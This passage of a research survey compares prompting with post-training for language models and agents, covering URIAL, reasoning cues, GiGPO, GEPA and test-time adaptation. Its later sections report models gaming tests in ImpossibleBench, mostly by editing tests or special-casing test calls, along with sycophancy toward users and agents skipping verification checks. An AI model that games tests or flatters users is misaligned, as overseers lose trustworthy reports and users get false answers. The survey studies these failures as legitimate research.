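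Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt that stays the same for every request. It contains a system prompt and three example questions with answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective might get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where one fits, and a short summary. In the last example, the assistant declines to help with torture but offers sympathy and other suggestions.

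GPT-4 scored, from 1 to 5, the answers to 800 ordinary requests on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Developer's trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |
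| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised fine-tuning) |

The prompt closed most of the gap for the smallest model, and the other two performed slightly better with it than their trained versions did. The trained versions also made some mistakes that the prompted ones avoided. The trained Mistral answered incorrectly that Facebook had not changed its company name, and the larger Llama 2 Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Even so, Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, and they expect that coding, mathematics and agents may still require training.

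### Harder tests of the same prompt

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, which they accessed through an OpenAI programme for researchers. They used MT-Bench, a test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

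| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: trained version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL did well on Llama 2, which Lin and colleagues had also tested, but fell well behind the trained versions of newer models. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the first-answer score with URIAL barely changed, while the trained version's score rose by 1.6 points. This suggests that Meta's post-training had improved a good deal, and that URIAL's early results looked good partly because the trained models it was compared with were weak.

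A simpler explanation for the low follow-up scores is that none of URIAL's examples included a follow-up question. When Zhao and colleagues extended each example by one turn, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original single-turn examples and adding three two-turn examples from another dataset, labelled as a separate group, raised the score to 6.71, still a point below the trained version.

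Some of URIAL's apparent success came from the text-generation settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, a newer version of the Mistral 7B base model scored 6.61 on the first answer without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. With other settings, the base model without examples often did much worse, while the trained version scored about the same throughout. Fine-tuning had apparently made low-quality continuations so unlikely that random sampling rarely picked them.

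When Zhao and colleagues paired each URIAL question with the answer to a different one, Mistral's score fell from 6.99 to 5.04, below its score with no examples. Removing the questions and keeping the original answers lowered the score only from 6.99 to 6.94. Removing the system prompt's rules also had little effect, so the prompt seems to work mostly by showing the model what an answer looks like.

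Scores on the first answer stopped rising after 10 to 30 examples. Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding more. Three extra examples, picked for their effect on the MT-Bench score, raised Llama 3.1 8B from 6.95 to 7.81, closer to the trained version's 8.27. The 7.81 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the examples on the same test, though the longer prompt also did better on a second benchmark.

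Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, which removes the advantage developers have in data. On Mistral, the two methods were nearly equal on first answers with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning was better with more. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. But fine-tuning did better on follow-ups for both models, even though each example was a single question and answer. Answers to follow-ups got worse with more examples in the prompt and better with more in the training data.

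### What happens to the range of answers

Average scores do not show how much a model's answers vary. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, drew five answers to each question from Llama 2 7B and its chat version, using 434 short questions on disputed topics. They measured how much two answers $A$ and $B$ overlapped by treating each as a set of word stems:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

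The average overlap between answers to the same question was 0.17 for the base model, 0.23 with URIAL and 0.36 for the chat model. By this measure, training made the answers much more alike, and URIAL made them somewhat more alike.

The chat model's answers were also longer, averaging 412 words compared with the base model's 37. The base model usually answered yes or no, and its position could change between samples. The chat model more often gave both sides in a single answer. Lake and colleagues conclude that the variety previously found across answers now appeared within each one. Information that only the base model included was usually unhelpful. Getting both sides in one answer helps people who want a balanced overview, but may not help those who want five distinct opinions to choose from.

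Lake and colleagues then tried to get the base model to reproduce the chat model's answers. On a second set of 50 questions, the base model's answers under the best prompts had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's, compared with 0.34 among the chat model's own answers. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. They take this as evidence that alignment training does not extend what the base model can do.

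That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because the best prompts included a summary of the answer the base model was supposed to match. Someone without the chat model could not write that summary, and it supplied some of the content as well as the style. The test also checked whether some of the base model's samples were close to the chat model's answer, not whether all of them were. The experiment only included models of up to 7 billion parameters.

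### A two-token cue for reasoning

The dispute has since moved from style to reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and trained chat models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning abilities may not be so superficial. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that even a large gain in reasoning can depend on how an answer begins.

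Researchers compared Olmo-3-7B, an open-weight base model, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the base model answered 41.7% correctly and the trained model 75.1%. The researchers took the opening of each of the trained model's answers, up to two tokens after the first blank line, and had the base model write the rest. This raised the base model's accuracy to 77.7%. When the trained model continued the base model's openings instead, its accuracy was only 43.7%.

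Another test makes it unlikely that the trained model's openings helped by containing part of the solution. The researchers started every answer with the same cue, a full stop and blank line followed by "Okay", and the base model scored 0.779. They found this cue without using the trained model or any correct answers, by trying 20 openings that the base model was already likely to produce and choosing the one after which repeated attempts at the same problem agreed most often.

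In one problem, 834 music students make up two thirds of a school's students, and the model must find the total number of students. When its response began with "Answer", the base model wrote 1,002 and stopped, but when the response began with "Okay", it worked through the problem and reached the correct total of 1,251. In the researchers' own training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the "Okay" cue from 0.14 to 0.65.

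The cue works because of the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in the data used late in Olmo's initial training. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated this stage of training on a smaller scale, starting an answer with "Chicken" raised accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%. The base model had therefore already been trained on many examples of step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-3's training data did not include in this form. With the same kind of prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored no more than 2% with any opening the researchers tried.

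Other recent work supports the idea that reinforcement learning often selects reasoning a model can already do. According to Wang and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mainly shifts probability towards solutions the base model could already produce. Shao and colleagues reported in 2026 that even random rewards can improve some models' reasoning. But Olmo models with several stages of post-training scored 92% to 97% on MATH-500, well above the base model with its cue, so a good opening does not replace everything that full post-training adds.

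The cue experiment shows how training can improve results by making an existing behaviour more likely, as the formula for the RLHF optimum would predict. It does not test RLHF itself, because Wang and colleagues used verifiable rewards, not human preferences, in their own training runs. A correct answer to a mathematics problem may depend mostly on whether the model starts to work through it, while the qualities people prefer, such as tone, length and knowing when to refuse, may depend on choices throughout the answer.

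Some indirect evidence suggests that RLHF works in a similar way. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences between Llama 2 and its RLHF-trained version near the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues (2025) found that safety training can concentrate its changes in the first few tokens. A direct test would have a base model continue the opening of an RLHF-trained model's answer and ask people to judge the result.

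### Eliciting a behaviour and relying on it

The experiments above give the most support to the claim that a prompt can elicit the behaviour. They give less support to the claims that a prompt does so reliably, or that the behaviour would appear in every conversation without one.

The cue mostly made Olmo more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Without a cue, the base model solved a MATH-500 problem on a single attempt 42% of the time, but at least one of 16 attempts was correct on 94% of the problems. The cue raised the single-attempt figure to 78% and the 16-attempt figure only to 95%. The single-attempt gain is still a large improvement for a user who sees one answer and can't check it.

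A small formatting change can also remove most of a prompt's safety benefit, and such effects are hard to predict. On 200 unsafe requests, the Olmo base model gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time when its answer began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", but 42.4% of the time when it began with "Okay" and a comma, without the blank line.

Training's advantage is clearest when nobody supplies a special prompt. InstructGPT's answers were more truthful than GPT-3's even without an instruction to tell the truth. A base model that relies on URIAL needs the 1,011-token prompt in every conversation, although software can store the processed prompt to save computation. Users of closed-source assistants rarely get to choose between prompting a base model and using a trained one, since the models available to them have already been post-trained.

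But trained behaviour can also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained the larger Olmo-3-32B on mathematics with one prompt, and it scored 90% on MATH-500 with that prompt. With a differently worded prompt, the trained model scored 54%, only eight points above the base model. Starting its answers with a blank line and "Okay" raised the score to 92%.

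## With environment feedback, which improves results more, context or parameters?

In a direct comparison published in November 2026, agents with only a few dozen related tasks to learn from improved more by keeping their experience in the context than by training on it. With thousands of practice attempts at one kind of task, training can produce much larger gains. In nearly all the experiments behind these two findings, the feedback comes from a program that checks whether the task is complete or the answer is correct, rather than from human preferences, and the researchers use it to change the context, the parameters or both. The experiments therefore help show whether feedback should change the context or the parameters, but not whether environment feedback is better than the preferences used in RLHF.

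### ALFWorld and WebShop

Many of these comparisons use two simulated environments, ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld, on which researchers tested ReAct and Reflexion, is a text game about household chores with 4,639 tasks of six kinds. The agent may have to put an object somewhere, clean, heat or cool it first, examine it under a lamp, or move two objects. WebShop is an online shop with 1.1 million products and 12,000 shopping requests, such as one for a heather-grey tuxedo shirt in youth size 3T that costs less than $50. The agent has to search, open product pages, choose the right colour and size, and press the buy button.

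Both tests are still in use. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) used them to evaluate a training method that finds unnecessary steps by replaying successful attempts with steps removed.

### A small trained model against prompted closed ones

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) found in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model trained on these tasks can beat much larger closed models that receive only a prompt. Their method, GiGPO, extends GRPO, which compares attempts within a group and gives every step in an attempt the same credit. In ALFWorld, where an attempt can take 50 steps, that credit doesn't distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't.

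GiGPO adds a second comparison. Because all the attempts in a group start from the same place, many of them pass through the same states, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO collects everything the agent did from that state and compares what followed. In the simpler of its two versions, the advantage of the action at step $t$ is

$$A_t = \underbrace{\big(R - \text{mean over the group}\big)}_{\text{whole attempt}} + \underbrace{\big(R_t - \text{mean over the same state}\big)}_{\text{this step}}, \qquad R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} 0.95^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

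Here $R$ is the attempt's total reward, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and the factor 0.95 makes later rewards count less.

Suppose an agent in WebShop opens the wrong product, returns to the search results, opens the right one and buys it, which earns 10 points. The purchase comes four steps after the agent clicks the wrong product and two steps after it clicks the right one, so $R_t$ is 8.1 for the first click and 9.0 for the second. In another attempt, the agent clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the product, so $R_t$ is 0. Subtracting the average of 5.7 gives step advantages of 2.4, 3.3 and −5.7. Plain GRPO would give the two product clicks equal credit.

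The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 48.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt only | 60.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with ReAct | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with Reflexion | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained with GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained with GiGPO | 90.2% | 75.2% |

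The rows for Qwen2.5 7B are the most informative because they start from the same model. With GiGPO training, it scored 47 points higher on ALFWorld than with Reflexion, but the training required 19,200 attempts (150 rounds of 128) on four high-end chips.

### What the closed models lacked

The rows for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are weaker evidence about what prompting can do, because in this experiment only the trained model had practised on the six kinds of chore being tested.

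The prompt was also sparse. The template that Feng and colleagues describe lists the permitted actions but contains no worked examples, and it shows the agent only its last two actions and what it saw. In one of their examples, the agent has to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine. By step 7, the prompt no longer includes the first four steps, so the agent cannot tell which cupboards it has already checked. A trained model works under the same limit but can learn a sensible search order, so an untrained one would probably gain more from a full history.

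Older results suggest that better prompts would have made a large difference. PaLM with ReAct and GPT-3.5 with AdaPlanner, both given worked examples in the prompt, completed more ALFWorld tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. The test conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but a prompted model can clearly achieve more than 60%.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also old by now. A fairer test would give a current closed model worked examples and its full history, and let it write lessons from several attempts. The experiment does show that a small model can become very good at a narrow job when its owner can train it and the environment can score thousands of attempts.

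### Rewriting the prompt with GEPA

Prompt optimisation offers users of closed models something closer to training, because it also learns from many scored attempts. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*, searches for better prompts while leaving the parameters fixed. It starts with a simple prompt and a set of tasks with a way to score them, then repeats four steps:

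1. It runs the current prompt on three training tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
2. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the average score has improved, it tests the prompt on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.
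4. It picks a prompt from the pool to revise next.

The choice in the last step keeps the pool varied. Suppose prompt A solves validation tasks 1 and 2, B solves only task 3, and C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C because A solves both task 1 and task 2. It keeps B, despite its low average, because no other prompt solves task 3. It then picks A two thirds of the time and B one third, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each has the best score. On four test tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always revised the best prompt so far.

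One of the prompts was for a system that answers questions using several Wikipedia articles. The original instruction for the second search was only to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first article. GEPA's version includes the advice that the missing article is often about something broader that the first one mentions. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the whole region, the model should search for the region. A person can read this advice and correct it.

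Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using the open-weight model Qwen3 8B:

| Task | Untouched model | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions about the output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (getting help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
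| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

In the version published at a 2026 conference, Agrawal and colleagues summarise this as an average lead of 6 percentage points over GRPO, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The 35-fold figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But GEPA's improvement on that task was small, and GRPO scored below the original model. GEPA's whole search averaged 3,936 rollouts per task, about a sixth of GRPO's total.

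GEPA also received more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA, its written feedback listed the articles the system still had to find, while GRPO received only a score. Some of GEPA's lead may therefore come from richer feedback rather than from putting the feedback in the prompt. GRPO's gains were small on several tasks, so its settings may have been poor. The researchers tried several settings by hand, and on a simpler version of HoVer they also trained all the weights instead of a small LoRA adapter. GEPA kept a similar lead in that test.

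GRPO did better only on AIME, where written advice may be less useful than practice at reasoning. The test has 30 problems, and each system attempted them five times, so GRPO's six-point lead is nine more correct answers in 150 attempts.

### What the search costs

GEPA needs only API access. Running it on all six tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini cost $86, about $14 per task, and raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2. GRPO needed a high-end chip for training and others to generate the rollouts, but Agrawal and colleagues do not give its dollar cost, so the figures do not show how much money GEPA saves.

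The optimised prompts are longer than the originals, so the user pays for more text on every call. They are still up to nine times shorter than those from MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that adds worked examples to prompts.

Optimised prompts can also transfer between models. Prompts that GEPA had optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from optimising on GPT-4.1 mini directly. A LoRA adapter trained for Qwen would be useless on GPT-4.1 mini. This is a considerable advantage for a company whose provider keeps retiring models.

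Training-Free GRPO also learns without changing the parameters. Like GRPO, it scores a group of attempts at the same problem, but a language model then compares the better attempts with the worse ones and writes down what made the difference. The model keeps these lessons in a list, which it can extend, correct or prune after later groups, and the list becomes part of the prompt for new problems. Unlike Reflexion's notes, these lessons are meant to help with other tasks of the same kind.

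### Context, parameters and both

GEPA and GRPO receive different information and use different numbers of attempts. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, set up a more even comparison. They used one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 bugs in xarray, a Python software library
- 21 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps, mostly involving files
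- 22 temperature or melting-point measurements in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory
- 44 faulty queries to a financial database

The agent works through the tasks in one environment in random order. It makes 16 separate attempts at each task, learns from the results, makes another 16 attempts, learns from those and moves on. Only the first 16 attempts at each task count towards its score, so the score measures whether earlier tasks help with new ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with five different task orders.

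The context method places up to about 76,000 tokens of records from earlier attempts, including what the environment returned, before the new task. It adds no summaries or written lessons. The researchers tried four rules for choosing the attempts, and the best kept one success per task and stopped adding more when the space was full. To update the parameters, they used GRPO to train a LoRA adapter that carried over from task to task. They also tested SDPO, in which a copy of the model is given a successful attempt or the written feedback, and the agent is trained to match the copy's token probabilities.

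The table gives the percentage of first attempts that succeeded, with the best context rule.

| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context alone | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

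Changing only the context raised the average by 20.6 points, while training only the parameters with GRPO raised it by 8.2. Even the worst of the four context rules reached 43.5%, well above GRPO. GRPO was very slightly ahead only in the database environment, which had twice as many tasks as the other environments and so gave it more to train on.

Adding GRPO to the best context rule improved results by only 2.2 points. The combination beat context alone in four of the five task orders but did worse on AppWorld. GRPO helped most, by 6.3 points, with a context rule that also kept failed attempts. In two other environments, with 32 and 64 tasks, GRPO added 6.4 and 4.3 points, though each test used only one task order.

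The two methods seem to store partly different information. After one run on xarray, the combined agent solved 43.8% of the tasks when it repeated them. Without its stored attempts, it solved 32.1%, and without its trained adapter, 23.6%. In AppWorld, the stored attempts provided most of the benefit, and the adapter alone did worse than the original model. The agent had already seen all these tasks, so some of the improvement may be memorisation.

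SDPO is relevant to the comparison between GEPA and GRPO because it can use written feedback, as GEPA does, but learns by updating the parameters. Used alone, it did slightly worse than no learning, and it lowered the average under two of the four context rules. Better feedback is evidently not enough if the training method uses it poorly.

### Skipped checks

Stored experience made the agents faster. In AppWorld they almost stopped looking up how each app works, because earlier attempts already contained the instructions. They also searched less code in xarray and looked around fewer rooms in ScienceWorld. But agents that used only context often skipped checks that the new task required.

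This was clearest with the database. The agent could run a query to test its answer before submitting it, and the untrained model usually did. With stored attempts in its context, the agent increasingly submitted an answer straight away. On the last task of one run, none of its 16 attempts included a test query, while every attempt by the untrained model and the GRPO agent did. Adding GRPO to the context method restored the test queries over the course of the run, but not the repeated lookups.

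One AppWorld task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally between a user and three roommates. In one attempt, the context-only agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted. The agent also trained with GRPO worked out the correct share, $29.75, and read back its three payment requests before finishing. All 16 of its attempts succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 for the context-only agent.

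Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that GRPO corrects habits that the old examples encourage but the current task does not reward. They do not claim that the extra checks caused the higher scores, and some of their examples give reason for doubt. On that last database task, every attempt by every agent failed because the grader required the rows in an order that the instructions did not specify. On another task, agents with context and GRPO always ran a query first and passed 2 of 16 attempts, while agents with context and SDPO never did and passed 6. An experiment that forced or prevented the checks could show whether they improve scores.

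A user of a closed model cannot train it with GRPO, but can tell the agent to test each answer before submitting it, or have software refuse untested answers. The experiment tested neither option, so it is unclear how much of GRPO's extra benefit a good instruction could provide.

### When the tasks change

The advantage of context is less clear when an agent has to move from one kind of task to another. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested eight methods on Qwen3 8B in a series of stages. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, changed only the prompt. ACE keeps a playbook of advice in a text file and adds, keeps or drops entries. Both methods began each stage with the prompt or playbook from the previous one.

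In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. SDFT, which trains the model on new examples while keeping it close to its previous version, was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

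Formatting may explain some of what GEPA lost. Each subject required a different answer format, and answers in the wrong format scored zero, so rewriting the prompt for biology could make a correct financial answer fail. In practice, a user would keep the old finance prompt and switch back to it. The test shows the drawback of using one evolving prompt for every subject, which matters only when the agent cannot tell which prompt it needs.

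A second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA did best on the new facts, but its score on facts that had not changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO learned less, but without the same loss. The trade-off between new and old facts largely disappeared in a cleaner version of the test, which removed cosmetic edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Noisy data may therefore explain much of the original result.

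The third test was to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. The stages covered 2015 to 2020. GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting later years, but so did GRPO, because share prices are a very noisy reward. The methods that stayed close to the previous model did better. Small differences mean little with only 50 test reports per year, but GRPO's failure shows that updating the parameters is not enough by itself to make what a model learns last.

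ACE did better on chains of related actions in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Its playbook helped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at every chain length, and raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. In this task, lessons from earlier chains still applied to later ones.

### Why the results disagree

Other studies also disagree. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite one in which weight updates worked better than context for following adversarial instructions, and another, WHALE, in which the better option depended on the subject. Four differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement.

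The amount of practice varied widely. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' test, GRPO training had used 672 to 1,408 attempts per environment by the end of a run, and the score included tasks attempted before the model had learned much. GiGPO's model had 19,200 attempts before its final test. A stored success can help on the next task, while a training update changes the model only slightly. But more practice does not guarantee a large gain. On HotpotQA, GRPO improved the score by one point after 24,000 rollouts.

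Starting ability matters more for prompting than for training, at least on ALFWorld. Reflexion raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 42.7% but the 1.5-billion-parameter version only to 21.8%. After GiGPO training, the larger model scored 90.2% and the smaller one 86.1%. The smaller model had started at 4.1%, so successes were rare at first, but training in the environment allowed enough attempts to find them. But on GEPA's six tasks, the unoptimized GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.0, above the 48.9 of Qwen3 8B after GRPO. Someone choosing between a prompted closed model and a trained small one should first check how well the closed model does without help.

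Context has more of an advantage over parameters when tasks are similar, because an old attempt can contain facts that a new task needs. The 21 AppWorld tasks came from only seven templates, with three variants of each, so an agent that had solved one variant already had nearly all the steps for the next. Context brought much smaller gains on the database, where knowing how an old query was repaired does not show whether a new one is correct. Stored attempts can also mislead an agent in a new setting. When Mirtaheri and colleagues moved an agent's stored attempts to a different environment, the attempts improved results on xarray but lowered them on AppWorld.

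A user can correct an outdated fact in a prompt immediately, without risking the model's other knowledge. But an automatic optimiser can drop advice that only earlier tasks needed, because it keeps whatever raises the score on the current tasks. Training carries the same risk, so SDFT keeps the model close to its previous version. GEPA could reduce the risk by including some old tasks in its validation set, but Harrington and colleagues' version did not revisit them.

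## Which trained behaviours can a prompt override?

A prompt can usually change the format, tone or topic of a post-trained model's answers. It is less reliable against habits that training rewarded, such as agreeing with the user or making a program pass its tests. Even then, the right sentence sometimes removes nearly all of the behaviour. Prompts can also fail to make a model hide a skill. The wording matters a lot, especially whether it gives the model an acceptable alternative.

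### Playing a part

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well five open-weight models follow a system prompt. The models scored between 64% and 79% on the strict measure of IFEval, which tests checkable requirements such as length limits and output formats. Four of the five models date from 2024, so current models may well do better.

Models had more trouble playing less capable characters. A model playing a six-year-old correctly gave the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. When the prompt specified a writer's age, the models missed the target reading level by 1.7 to 3.4 school grades on average. Qwen 2.5 14B solved 92.5% of a set of school maths problems when playing a strong student and 91% when playing a weak one.

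Dong and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which rewards correct and articulate answers. That is plausible, but the models differed a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3.1 32B had also been through post-training, yet the weak-student prompt brought them down to 43% and 19% respectively.

In one test, the system prompt limited the model to a single field, such as medicine, and told it to refuse all other questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 18% of ordinary off-topic questions and 1% of those written to get around the restriction. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 66% of the ordinary off-topic questions, but also nearly half of the on-topic ones.

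### Turning up the system prompt

Dong and colleagues strengthen a system prompt by contrasting it with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". At each step, the software computes the next token's probability under the desired prompt, $p_s$, and under the default prompt, $p_d$. It then favours tokens that the desired prompt makes more likely:

$$p_\lambda(y_t) \;\propto\; p_s(y_t)\left(\frac{p_s(y_t)}{p_d(y_t)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

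Suppose a model playing the six-year-old can start its answer with either "1,538" or "Really". The probabilities are 70% and 30% under the child prompt, and 95% and 5% under the default prompt. With λ = 0, the model usually gives the exact figure. With λ = 1, the probability of "1,538" falls to 22% and that of "Really" rises to 78%.

This cut Qwen 2.5 14B's score as a weak student from 91% to 31.5% at λ = 1 and 11% at λ = 2. The stronger setting also lowered the strong student's score from 92.5% to 75.5%. On IFEval, λ = 1 improved every model's score by 1 to 8.5 points, but at λ = 2 four of the five models did worse than with the ordinary prompt.

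The off-topic test had a similar trade-off. Llama's refusals of ordinary off-topic questions rose from 18% to 61% at λ = 1, but its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 99% to 73%. Acceptance fell for all five models in Dong and colleagues' results, although they describe it as stable or even rising.

A user who can't see output probabilities can't apply this method. It requires the probability of every possible next token under both prompts, which is why the experiments used open-weight models. An interface that returns probabilities for the top few tokens might allow a rough version if it also lets the user continue a half-written answer, but each token would take two requests. A more practical substitute is to generate several complete answers and have a second model pick the one that best fits the role, though this only helps if at least one answer fits it.

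### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested how much it depends on the wording of the request, using nine open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote each situation in eight versions. One was neutral, and six added a line in which the user, for example, sounded confident, sounded upset or asked for reassurance. The last told the model to judge independently instead of following the user's perspective.

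That instruction tended to reduce sycophancy, while requests for reassurance and signs of distress often increased it. So a user's words can weaken the effect of a developer's instruction, since both are in the same context. On open-ended questions about personal dilemmas, the models' answers mostly stayed sycophantic whatever the wording.

The researchers also scored how much each model's behaviour changed between versions. If $m$ of the eight answers to a situation are sycophantic, the score is the share of pairs that differ:

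$$\frac{m(8-m)}{28}$$

A model that flatters the user in four of the eight versions scores 0.57, and one that does so in all eight scores zero. A low score can therefore result from either sound judgement or agreeing with everyone.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models and found that telling a model to put accuracy first pushed it towards cold and dismissive replies. They give the example of a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. Agreeing would be sycophantic, but a physics lecture that ignores the humiliation is a poor answer too. Their benchmark therefore scores sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledges what the user is going through.

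Each FIGS conversation has five user messages, written by another model that reacts to the answers and keeps pressing. Without the accuracy instruction, the tested models tended to give way gradually, which a single-question test would miss. Five exchanges is short compared with real use, so an instruction that holds for that long might still lose its effect over an afternoon's work.

### Cheating on impossible tests

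*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives coding models tasks that they can't complete without cheating, and measures how often they cheat. One version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For example, the existing test might expect a function to return 4 for a given input, while the new one expects 5. The prompt tells the model to follow the written specification, so a model whose program passes all the tests must have cheated. It might, for instance, have written a function that counts how often the tests have called it and changes its answer the second time.

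Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on short programming problems. The loosest told the model to implement the function and pass all the tests, and the next left out the instruction to pass them. With either prompt, GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models from 2025, cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain the problem if it found a flawed test, and added, "Do NOT try to carve out the code to pass the tests." With this prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from a high of 92% to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original, solvable problems.

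The same approach did much less on larger tasks involving real software projects.

| Change, on the larger tasks | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser prompt replaced by a strict one | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Looser prompt replaced by a strict one | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call a human, added to the strict prompt | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
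| Option to stop and call a human, added to the strict prompt | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop was a specific phrase the model could submit to end the task. Without it, the model had to keep submitting programs and kept receiving reports of failed tests, so the strict prompt's instruction to stop was hard to follow. This probably explains part of the difference. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

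Even a direct ban did not always work. All four prompts for the short problems included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS", and the instructions for the larger tasks also discouraged it. Yet when Claude models cheated on the larger tasks, they mainly modified the tests. A developer can enforce this rule without the prompt by making the test files read-only, but the model can still write code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but also made the models worse at the solvable tasks.

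### Why some bans work better than others

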